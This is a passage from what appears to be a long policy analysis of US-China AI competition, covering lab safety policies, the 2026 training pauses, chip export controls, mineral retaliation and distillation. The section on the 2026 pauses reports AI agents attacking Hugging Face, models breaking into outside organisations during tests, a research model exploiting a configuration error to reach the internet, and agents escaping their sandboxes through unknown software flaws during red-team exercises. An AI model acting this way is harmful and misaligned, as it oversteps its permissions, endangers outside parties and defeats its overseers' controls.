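The first row averages the slow period before April 2024 with the faster one after it. In the eight months around R1, OpenAI's models improved at about 11.5 points a year, below the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the whole period since 2024. The fastest improvement in the table came later, when Chinese labs were about as far behind as before and AI systems had begun to do more of the research.

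This is some evidence against a large reaction to R1, but it can't rule out a small one. An error of three points in either score, which is normal for this index, would change the middle figure by more than four points a year. If American labs had worked 10 percent faster because of China, they would have gained an extra 1.4 points a year, which would take more than two years to exceed the error in a single score. A reaction could also be delayed, because a lab that decides to build a larger data centre may not train a model in it for a year or two.

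Even a clear link between China's closeness and US speed could be an artifact of when labs release their models. Suppose the leader is six points ahead, both sides gain 12 points a year, and the leader releases nothing for three months. Its lead on the leaderboard falls to three points. When its next model restores the lead, the leader seems to have sped up because the rival got close, although its researchers may have worked at the same pace throughout. R1 partly fits this pattern, because it came out four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public, while OpenAI was finishing o1's successor.

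The index also lacks the most important comparison, the same American labs in the same years without a Chinese rival. The labs' written policies and their decisions to stop work are therefore useful evidence, because they show what the companies treated as a reason to go faster or slower.

### Which competitors the safety policies mean

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies that let them take competitors into account when deciding how careful to be. Neither company's competitor rules single out China.

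OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI would also need safeguards during development, and would halt development until it had specified them. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if "another frontier AI model developer" releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection.

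OpenAI's conditions require it to rigorously confirm that the other release has happened and to judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

This clause is about safeguards, not speed, although weaker requirements could let OpenAI release a model sooner. A Chinese lab that reached the High level and released its model without safeguards would meet the condition whether it was a month or a year behind OpenAI. Export controls could therefore delay when OpenAI might use a Chinese release as grounds for relaxing its rules, but they would make no difference if an American company released such a model first.

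Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to the idea that a lead makes it possible to slow down. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped that approach, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

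*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, adds another reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because declaring it could force the company to take burdensome measures or pause. The change may also be smaller than it looks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who took significant responsibility for the change, says that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

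Under the current version, if Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. "Highly capable" roughly means that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that it comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress, probably because AI was automating research. Anthropic may stop delaying once it no longer believes that it has "a significant lead". The policy doesn't specify how many months count as significant.

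A separate commitment covers close competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case for safety, it will delay its own work until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. Together, the two commitments produce different results depending on who is close behind:

| Closest American competitor | Best Chinese lab | What Anthropic has promised |
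|---|---|---|
| Far behind | Far behind | Delay as needed while its lead is significant |
| Close, with strong safety measures | Far behind | Delay until its own measures are as strong |
| Close, with strong safety measures | Close, with weak safety measures | No promise to delay |
| Close, with weak safety measures | Close or far behind | No promise to delay |

The second and third rows show that China's distance decides the outcome only when all the close American labs are careful. In that case, a wider gap would lead the company to promise a delay where it otherwise promises nothing. This puts permitted slowing into the company's rules, but on the same condition as the Davos argument, that the American labs can rely on one another.

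In the policy, Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in situations these promises don't cover. It can also revise the promises, as it did in February. So the policy is better evidence of how Anthropic thinks about its competitors than of what the company will do when one of these situations arises.

### The pauses of 2026

The leading labs slowed down in the summer of 2026, soon after Moonshot's Kimi K3 had made China look unusually close. In August, Siegler (2026) described the frontier as "sort of paused" in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. He compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the labs had no formal agreement to slow down.

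US labs paused some training because of problems with their own models. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported on 18 August. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks after some of its models broke into outside organisations during tests.

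In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments, and the agents succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to a statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Around the same time, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model didn't reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

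OpenAI attributed the September pause and restart to the state of its security, and neither newspaper's account mentions China. If a close rival prevented labs from pausing, a pause in August 2026 would have been unlikely. But these pauses don't show that labs can ignore their competitors. OpenAI stopped for two weeks in August and 11 days in September, which adds up to less than one month of a lead of about six months. A lab might accept losing that much time after a serious accident and still refuse to pause for half a year. OpenAI also paused only parts of the work, and its staff spent the time repairing systems that it needed for further training.

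The Hugging Face attack also helped prompt Amodei's September call to slow down. He worried that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He treated China as a limit on how much American labs could slow down, not as a reason to slow down.

Since October, Anthropic has done more than repair its systems. In late November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. It is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

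Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence so far that an American lab will slow down by choice. Anthropic announced it without waiting for a law or a matching promise from OpenAI, and so risked letting an American competitor gain on it. If Anthropic made no other progress during the delay, it would also lose almost a quarter of a six-month lead over China, but its staff can keep improving models that have already finished pretraining.

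Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining in November, so it probably decided on the delay before anyone could know what the new American rule on remote access would do. BIS had issued that rule two weeks before the announcement. There were also forecasts that China was about to fall further behind, including one that Tom's Hardware published only three days before the announcement. The reasons Amodei had been giving since September explain the delay without the rule or the forecasts.

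The steps he wants Congress to require would slow labs more. Parekh notes that the law would make labs wait 60 to 90 days, rather than 14, before using a new model to develop its successor. Ninety days is half of the current American lead, although a lab would lose less than 90 days of progress because its researchers and older models would keep working. A company that accepts a 14-day wait voluntarily but wants a law before accepting 90 days probably does care how close its competitors are.

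China's distance has mattered more to people arguing that the United States can risk a longer slowdown. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and thinks it matters more than a few months of research. As AI takes over more of the work of AI research, extra chips can do the work of extra researchers, so the country with more chips could slow down and still move faster than its rival later. That plan would fail if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or if the export controls broke down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limiting American labs' compute, or their use of AI in research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Both articles appeared after the pauses had begun, so they can't explain what the labs did in the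 summer, though they may influence what happens next.

### China in Washington's arguments

Even if US labs didn't respond to how far behind China is, the US government could, by regulating AI less when China is close and more when China falls behind. So far, the government has cited China mainly as a reason for policies it already wanted.

After R1, Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call" for American industry, according to The Hill. Sacks used the model to defend the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI, but the Republican Party had promised that repeal in its July 2024 platform, six months before R1. On 23 January 2025, before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek, Trump ordered his advisers to write a new plan to keep the United States dominant in AI.

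The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan told federal agencies to find and remove rules that hindered AI, and to consider how strictly a state regulated AI before giving it certain funds. It also called for better enforcement of the chip controls and for new controls on components of chipmaking machines. The plan therefore aimed to increase the US lead both by speeding up AI development at home and by slowing China's, and it made no provision for using any of that lead to proceed more cautiously.

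DeepSeek's influence is easier to see in some of the details. The plan encouraged American companies to release open-weight models, so that other countries would build on American technology. It also asked government testers to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Like OpenAI's reaction to R1, these measures were about whose models people would use.

The argument that regulation helps China doesn't always persuade lawmakers. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, and Senator Ted Cruz and other supporters said that a patchwork of state rules would let China win the AI race. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the measure from a budget bill. For many senators, fear of China didn't outweigh protecting children, musicians or their states' right to make laws. Trump returned to the idea in November, warning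 that China would easily catch up if 50 states each regulated AI. In December he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

US officials have been unwilling to slow down despite quite different estimates of the country's lead over China. According to 80,000 Hours, Sacks said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts". Trump estimated the lead at a year or more but was no readier to slow down.

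In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports that several people in Washington said tighter export controls would put the United States further ahead of China and make it more comfortable with slowing down. When Qian asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

Qian thinks American fears about Chinese AI don't follow the benchmarks. When Chinese models are clearly behind, people point to China's other strengths. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, although electricity is no use for AI without chips. People also mention Chinese researchers who have gone home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If Qian is right, a longer lead won't reassure officials, because they will find another reason to think that China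 is catching up. However, the evidence comes from conversations and public arguments made while the measured gap stayed at around seven months, and nobody has yet seen how the US government would behave with a two-year lead.

The government did become more interested in oversight during 2026. Siegler reported that by August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their release, and that other AI leaders had endorsed Demis Hassabis's proposal for a standards body to test them. The White House took up its plan soon after Kimi K3 made the American lead look smaller. As with the labs, accidents and dangerous capabilities seem to have influenced officials more than any change in China's position. Even this plan was a limited step towards slowing down, because testing a model before release needn't slow work on the next one.

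Trump refused to go further when Amodei called for pacing in September. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk had all supported Amodei, and Altman suggested to Trump that he could win the Nobel Peace Prize, according to Alberto Romero. Some commentators sided with Trump, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Trump's reason for refusing was not that he thought China was close, since he estimated the American lead at about twice what the benchmarks showed. Controls that added another two or three months to the real gap would therefore be unlikely to change his mind.

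## Where the denied chips go, and what lost sales and retaliation cost

There is little sign that American labs have eased off because China is behind, though the controls can also affect their speed in other ways. Chips that Nvidia can't sell to Chinese companies may go to American labs, which would speed them up. But chipmakers that lose Chinese customers may spend less on research, and China may retaliate by withholding materials that American industry needs. Either would slow American labs down.

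### When a denied chip helps an American lab

To finish an AI chip, factories join the processor, cut from a silicon wafer, to its high-bandwidth memory in a step called advanced packaging. If wafers, memory or packaging are scarce, they limit how many chips Nvidia can make, and every chip for China uses some of them. When Washington blocks a sale to China, Nvidia can use the same supplies for the next customer in the queue. That customer is probably American, since the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI compute. But the customer can use the extra chip only in a data centre with enough electricity to run it.

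Suppose American customers want 120 chips a year and Chinese customers want 30, and Nvidia divides whatever it can make in proportion to their orders.

| Situation | Chips running in the US if China can buy | Chips running in the US if China can't buy | Chips that nobody uses because of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories can make only 100 chips | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Factories can make only 100 chips, and US data centres have power for only 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
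| Factories can make all 150 chips | 120 | 120 | 30 |

The ban speeds up American labs only when chip factories can't fill every order. When they can, Nvidia loses a fifth of its sales and American labs gain nothing. So the supply argument for the controls tends to hold during shortages, and the lost-sales argument against them tends to hold when chips are plentiful.

Timing also matters, because a ban can't free parts already inside a finished chip. When the United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, and Huang said the chip had no other buyers, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). That was not quite right, since Duffy (2025) reported in *Nvidia says it’s missing out on China sales* that within months Nvidia had sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. Still,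 most of the chips Nvidia had already made for China didn't help American labs that spring.

### What is scarce in late 2026

Chips are currently scarcer than places to put them. Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October, double the figure a year earlier, and Kress told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). She said Nvidia was trying to get more wafers, packaging and substrates, the small boards that packaged chips sit on (IT Masters Mag, *Nvidia Q3 2027*). Memory may be in the shortest supply. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and factory capacity rose from $119 billion in the spring to $390 billion in October, and the company attributed the latest increase mainly to long-term memory contracts.

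Other companies describe the same shortage. AMD's chief executive says demand is outpacing supply, and the memory maker Micron has already sold more than 75 percent of what it will deliver in its 2027 financial year, according to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. TSMC's head, C.C. Wei, said in October that the gap between AI supply and demand was still large, United Daily News (2026) reported.

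All these companies want investors to believe that demand is strong, so their spending is better evidence than their statements. Nvidia is paying to expand its suppliers' factories, including through agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). It also plans to revise its prices next year to recover higher costs. Nvidia would be unlikely to do either if unsold chips were piling up.

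Electricity is short as well. Morgan Stanley estimates that American data-centre developers will have 34 percent less power than they need through 2028, a shortfall of about 32 gigawatts, even after they build their own generators. But the bank doesn't expect this to disrupt Nvidia's 2027 forecasts, partly because Nvidia's customers and power companies plan together, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, Broadcom Shielded From US Power Crunch; Memory Makers Exposed*. Money is a third limit. Kress said that many AI labs and smaller cloud companies were growing faster than their balance sheets could support. A chip freed from a Chinese order today will therefore probably run in the United States, though not necessarily at a frontier lab.

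That could change within two years. TSMC expects its second Arizona factory to start production in the third quarter of 2027 and an extra factory in Taiwan to start in the first half of 2028, according to Wallstreetcn (2026). If chip production grows faster than the electricity supply, chips denied to China in 2028 will help American labs less than chips denied now. Altman has also warned that several chipmakers are planning their expansion around the same few customers, who can only build data centres so fast.

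### Putting American buyers first

In 2025, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation backed the bill, argued that every advanced chip sold abroad was one the United States couldn't use to speed up its own research, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*.

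The bill covered sales to China and about two dozen other "countries of concern". To get an export licence, a chipmaker would have had to give American buyers a right of first refusal and advertise the chips to them for at least 15 business days (ExecutiveGov). It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders (Baker Botts' *"America First" for AI Chips*) and wasn't offering foreign buyers better prices (Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*).

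The backlog condition would have mattered most. It would have effectively banned sales of a chip to China for as long as American buyers were waiting for it. Denying China a chip stops helping American labs at roughly the point when that waiting list clears, so the supply argument supports the bill more than it supports a permanent ban.

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, by 77 votes to 20 (Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). Sacks had urged Republican senators to drop it (Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*). Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that it would damage the world market for American chips. Microsoft, which buys AI chips, supported the act, and Nvidia, which sells them, opposed it (Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers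 for AI chips*). The House version of the defence bill didn't include the act, and Congress left it out of the final law.

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales included a milder version, the exporter's promise that Chinese orders wouldn't delay American ones or take factory capacity from them. The promise about capacity is hard to check because the H200 and Nvidia's newer chips rely on the same memory and packaging suppliers. If memory is the bottleneck, any newly made H200 for China uses memory that could have gone into a chip for an American customer.

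Nvidia denies that its sales to China leave American customers short of chips. In August 2025 its CEO, Jensen Huang, said that the H100 and H200 were sold out. According to Transformer, the company later partly retracted this, distinguishing between chips that cloud companies had rented out and chips that Nvidia could still sell. It said it had enough H100s and H200s to fill every order, and that making H20s for China didn't reduce its supply of other products.

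That may have been true of the H20, an older design that Nvidia had in stock. But NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that Kress expected strong results despite the export rule of November 2026 because of "demand far exceeding supply", which is hard to reconcile with that claim. If Nvidia can lose Chinese business without losing revenue, other customers must be buying the chips.

### How many chips American labs could gain

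By Epoch AI's forecast, Nvidia's 2026 output will equal 23 million H100s, or about as many H200s. Suppose Nvidia can turn capacity meant for Chinese orders into the same amount of computing power for everyone else, and shares it in proportion to what each customer already buys. If T is Nvidia's total output and D is the part that would have gone to China, every other customer's purchases rise by

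D / (T − D)

The table applies this to three measures of Chinese demand. The last column converts compute into months of progress, using the Institute for Progress's rate of about 3.25 months per doubling.

| Chips withheld from China | Share of Nvidia's output | Rise in other customers' purchases | Progress gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as Nvidia sold China in the quarter to October 2026 | 2% | 2% | 3 days |
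| All 880,000 that BIS had approved by May 2026 | 4% | 4% | 6 days |
| All 3.4 million that Chinese buyers had requested | 15% | 17% | 23 days |

The first row compares revenue instead of chips. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips that quarter, out of $107.6 billion in data-centre sales, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The other rows slightly overstate the effect, because the totals include some AMD chips, and Chinese buyers may have inflated the requests in the last row.

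A 2025 estimate suggests a similar upper limit. City Journal reported that Nvidia had at least 1.3 million H20s destined for China, while TSMC planned to make more than 10 million Nvidia chips in 2026. If the capacity used for those H20s had gone to other customers, they would have received up to 15 percent more chips.

American labs could gain more if Nvidia used the freed parts in newer designs. Nvidia's published specifications give the H200 six stacks of memory and the B200 eight, but more than twice the computing power to the B200. Each stack therefore supports about 1.7 times as much computing in a B200. If memory were the only scarce part, the 17 percent in the last row would become about 30 percent, and the gain would be five weeks of progress instead of three.

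Until November 2026, though, the controls didn't free as many chips as they seemed to, because Chinese companies rented many of the same chips abroad. The new rule could change that. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard. Nvidia expects to sell about $130 billion this quarter, or $520 billion a year at that rate, so the forecast loss is 8 to 12 percent of its sales. If other customers took all of those chips, they could buy 9 to 14 percent more, which would be worth roughly two weeks of progress.

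Beijing has held up 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, almost 3 percent of Nvidia's output for the year, and these chips are helping nobody. Nvidia has also halted its sales to China, but that may not last, because on 23 November, with Trump's help, the company reinstated Huang, who favours selling to China, as chief executive.

### Why lost sales haven't cut Nvidia's research

The best evidence that export controls hurt American suppliers comes from a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Crosignani, Silva and colleagues, which examined American companies whose Chinese customers had come under controls. These suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds* gives the average loss as $857 million per supplier. Together, the two figures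 imply about 150 suppliers.

These suppliers also failed to replace the customers they lost. In the three years after the controls, they formed no new supply relationships at home or in allied countries, according to the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics. They also became warier of other Chinese customers, partly because those customers might pass the goods on to a restricted company.

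Denied chips could still go to American labs despite this finding, because Nvidia doesn't need a new customer to replace a Chinese one. It can send more chips to Microsoft or Meta, which already buy from it, and a count of new relationships would miss those sales. The study also averages over suppliers of many technologies, most of which didn't have customers waiting for more supply. The fall in profits suggests that existing customers usually didn't make up for the lost sales. So the study is good evidence about an ordinary supplier, but weaker evidence about a company that can't make enough of its product. It also measured market value and profits, which are at most indirect evidence about research.

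ITIF's model estimates research spending using a fixed ratio of research to revenue, so in the model a company that loses 13 percent of its revenue cuts its research by 13 percent. China accounted for 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year ending in January 2025, and for about 2 percent in the latest quarter. Nvidia's operating expenses, which are mostly research and development, still rose.

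| Quarter ending | Revenue | Operating expenses | Operating expenses as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion | $4.3 billion | 12% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $5.8 billion | 10% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | about $9 billion | 8% |

The figures for the first two quarters come from NVIDIA (2025). The last figure follows from the revenue, profit margin and operating profit that Hardwareluxx reported.

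The model and the outcome differ partly because demand from other customers grew sharply. That growth doesn't prove ITIF's model wrong, because the model holds everything but China constant, and Nvidia's research budget might have grown even faster with Chinese sales. But the model leaves out waiting lists like Nvidia's. It also assumes that revenue limits research, yet Nvidia gave shareholders $37 billion in dividends and share buybacks in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year, and a company with that much spare cash can lose a large customer without cancelling a chip design.

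Losing Chinese sales cost Nvidia money at first. After the H20 ban, it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market*. Those sales would have added to the $46.7 billion in revenue it actually made that quarter, because it had designed the H20 for China and couldn't quickly offer something else. Yet its operating expenses rose again the quarter after.

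The loss could matter more over five years. If factories catch up with demand, losing Chinese customers will again mean losing sales. In May 2025 Kress expected the Chinese market for AI chips to grow to nearly $50 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia takes $4.5bn hit due to export restrictions*. Over the past year, Nvidia's operating expenses rose by about 6 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, and they average 8 cents per dollar. At those rates, losing $50 billion in annual sales without replacing them would reduce its operating expenses by $3 billion to $4 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the current total. Because a new chip takes years to design, American labs would notice the effect only around the end of the decade.

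### Minerals and the trade truce

China's main way to retaliate is to restrict mineral exports. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in products from semiconductors to military equipment. China makes 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

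In April 2025 China also restricted exports of seven rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic parts. It was responding to Trump's tariffs, so the restrictions can't be attributed entirely to the chip controls. In October 2025 it announced broader rules, under which manufacturers outside China would have needed Chinese licences for products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Beijing would have reviewed uses in advanced chipmaking case by case. These rules were a bigger threat to American AI than the earlier ban, because most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan by TSMC, which can still get Chinese minerals under a ban on shipments to the United States.

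Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea in late October 2025, and the following month China suspended many of these measures for a year. It has since extended the suspensions briefly. The pause on the wider rare-earth controls now runs until 10 January 2027, the day the truce expires, and the pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban runs until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that even during the truce, exporters need Chinese licences for these minerals and may not sell them to American military users.

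The November rule on remote access tested the truce. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Beijing could have retaliated by letting the mineral suspension lapse, but extended it a week later. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that China was being patient while Washington decided what to do, and that it had "many options", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Xi also wants calm relations with the United States before a Communist Party congress in 2027.

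The truce has looked weaker since then. The Trump administration announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods and said it could double the rate (The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026)). On 30 November China imposed worldwide export controls on some advanced robots and their parts, and hours later the US government warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China (The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

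China could also withhold equipment that American data centres need. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that the American AI boom "relies on many data center components from China", though he didn't say how many or which. Chinese companies are major suppliers of batteries, electrical equipment and the optical modules that carry data between servers. Losing electrical equipment would do the most harm if power became the main limit on American labs.

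So far the threat of retaliation has affected American policy more than American data centres. Chan said Washington has to "tread carefully" because of China's hold on rare earths. China used that hold in 2025 to make Trump retreat from tariffs above 100 percent and to stop a proposed rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under American sanctions. The same threat makes Washington hesitate to tighten the chip controls, and so reduces whatever effect the controls have on either country's labs.

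### The size of each effect, now and by 2031

Of these possibilities, a break in the truce would harm American labs the most, but nobody knows how much. If the labs' compute would otherwise double every year, and missing components stopped them from installing any new chips for three months, they would lose a quarter of a doubling, or about 25 days of progress by the Institute for Progress's conversion. That is slightly more than they would gain from receiving every chip that Chinese buyers requested.

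| Effect on American labs | In late 2026 | Over the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that go to them instead of China | Faster, by a few days to about five weeks | Faster while the chip shortage lasts, then little or nothing |
| Less research by chipmakers | Close to nothing | Slower if a glut replaces the shortage, with Nvidia's spending perhaps a tenth lower |
| Chinese retaliation | Close to nothing while the truce holds | Slower by about 25 days for each three-month halt in installing chips |

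For now, the controls probably speed American labs up a little. The freed chips already have buyers, Nvidia's research budget is growing, and China is still exporting the minerals. The upper estimate of five weeks depends on Chinese buyers having wanted all 3.4 million chips and on memory being the only scarce part. A gain of one to three weeks seems more likely.

By 2031 the small gain to US AI progress could become a loss. The gain would last if the chip shortage did, but if chips became plentiful, it would disappear and the lost Chinese sales would begin to slow the development of new chips. Retaliation could come at any time, and the harm would depend on how long it lasted and how quickly American companies found other suppliers.

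## How ideas pass between US and Chinese labs

The chip controls could also affect American labs by leaving them fewer Chinese ideas to borrow. Chinese labs learn even more from American ones, perhaps so much that they would slow down if American labs did.

### Chinese methods in American models

DeepSeek published its two best-known methods in 2024. One of them, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. A language model stores information about every earlier word in a conversation for later reference. DeepSeek's method compresses this information, and the company reports a reduction of more than 90 percent in the first model that used it.

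The other, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the training software compares each attempt with the rest:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are right and score 1, while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer therefore gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones. Earlier methods usually trained a second large model to predict how well each attempt should do. GRPO doesn't need that second model, which saves computing power.

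American developers soon took up GRPO. Microsoft used it for Phi-4-reasoning-plus in April 2025, and Nvidia used it for its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models. None of these were frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their training, so outsiders can't tell how much they have borrowed from DeepSeek.

American companies also build products on Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Brookings. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one and can charge much less than OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a Western lab whose model, Inkling, learned partly from Moonshot's Kimi. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' outputs this way. If a Chinese lab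 has copied an American model, a smaller American lab can therefore legally use the Chinese copy to teach its own model some of the same skills.

These products save American companies money, but they don't make GPT or Claude more capable. Published methods matter more to the frontier labs. A method that let them do the same work with 10 percent less compute would be worth about two weeks of progress, by the Institute for Progress's conversion of compute into time. The labs probably gain about as much from the chips denied to China, so missing one such method could cancel that gain.

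### Does a shortage produce more ideas?

Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs concentrate on efficiency "largely out of necessity". Models use a process called attention to relate each word to earlier ones. DeepSeek developed a form of attention that needs less computation, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot designed another that can handle up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Alibaba and Moonshot also shrink their models by storing the numbers inside them less precisely. If the controls caused some of this work, they may have given American labs more to borrow.

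In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho doubts that a compute shortage makes labs more inventive overall. He accepts that it may encourage risky experiments, because a lab loses less when a new method ruins a smaller training run. But like Anthropic, he argues that labs with more compute can test more ideas, since most compute goes on experiments. Some methods also save more compute in larger training runs. Richer labs can also hire better researchers. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek.

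Ho points out that Google and OpenAI developed the modern language model, the scaling laws and reasoning models. But both companies also started early and employed many of the best researchers, so their record doesn't show how much compute mattered. Still, his argument about experiments is convincing. A chip shortage probably means that Chinese labs can test fewer ideas and put more of their effort into saving compute. American labs are also short of chips, so they could use the resulting techniques.

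Nobody has measured whether the controls have increased or reduced what American labs learn from China. Commercial decisions about openness could matter more than the controls, because American researchers can learn much less from a Chinese lab that stops publishing, however many chips it has. Baidu started releasing open-weight models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has recently shown signs of keeping more of its models closed.

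### Distillation and drafting

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, has become more useful as labs have turned to reinforcement learning. American labs now spend more than half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A model may need a huge number of attempts to learn to solve a hard problem, but another model can learn from just the successful ones.

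ChinaTalk uses "drafting" for everything a follower gains from coming second, after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind the leader. It includes distillation, copying proven methods, and stealing secrets. A follower can also buy training data more cheaply. If one of two otherwise identical labs waits a few months and buys the same data for a tenth of the price, it gets the same results and has money left for something else.

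Copying a published result can be quick even without access to the original model. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less compute. American labs can copy Chinese methods in the same way. But only a lab that is behind can train its model on the outputs of a rival's better one, so this technique, called distillation, narrows the gap in a way that shared methods may not.

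Chinese labs distill US models on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed about 16 million suspicious exchanges between Chinese labs and Claude, roughly 13 million of them from MiniMax. By September it had linked more than 180 million messages over five months to five Chinese companies, including 151 million from Alibaba. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic research into ordinary industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. But much of that work aims to make small models cheaper to run and doesn't compete with frontier models.

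The chip controls encourage distillation. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a former ByteDance researcher who said a shortage of chips and good data had led some labs to distil Claude instead of building their own training systems. To that extent, the controls make Chinese labs more dependent on American progress.

### How much distillation is worth

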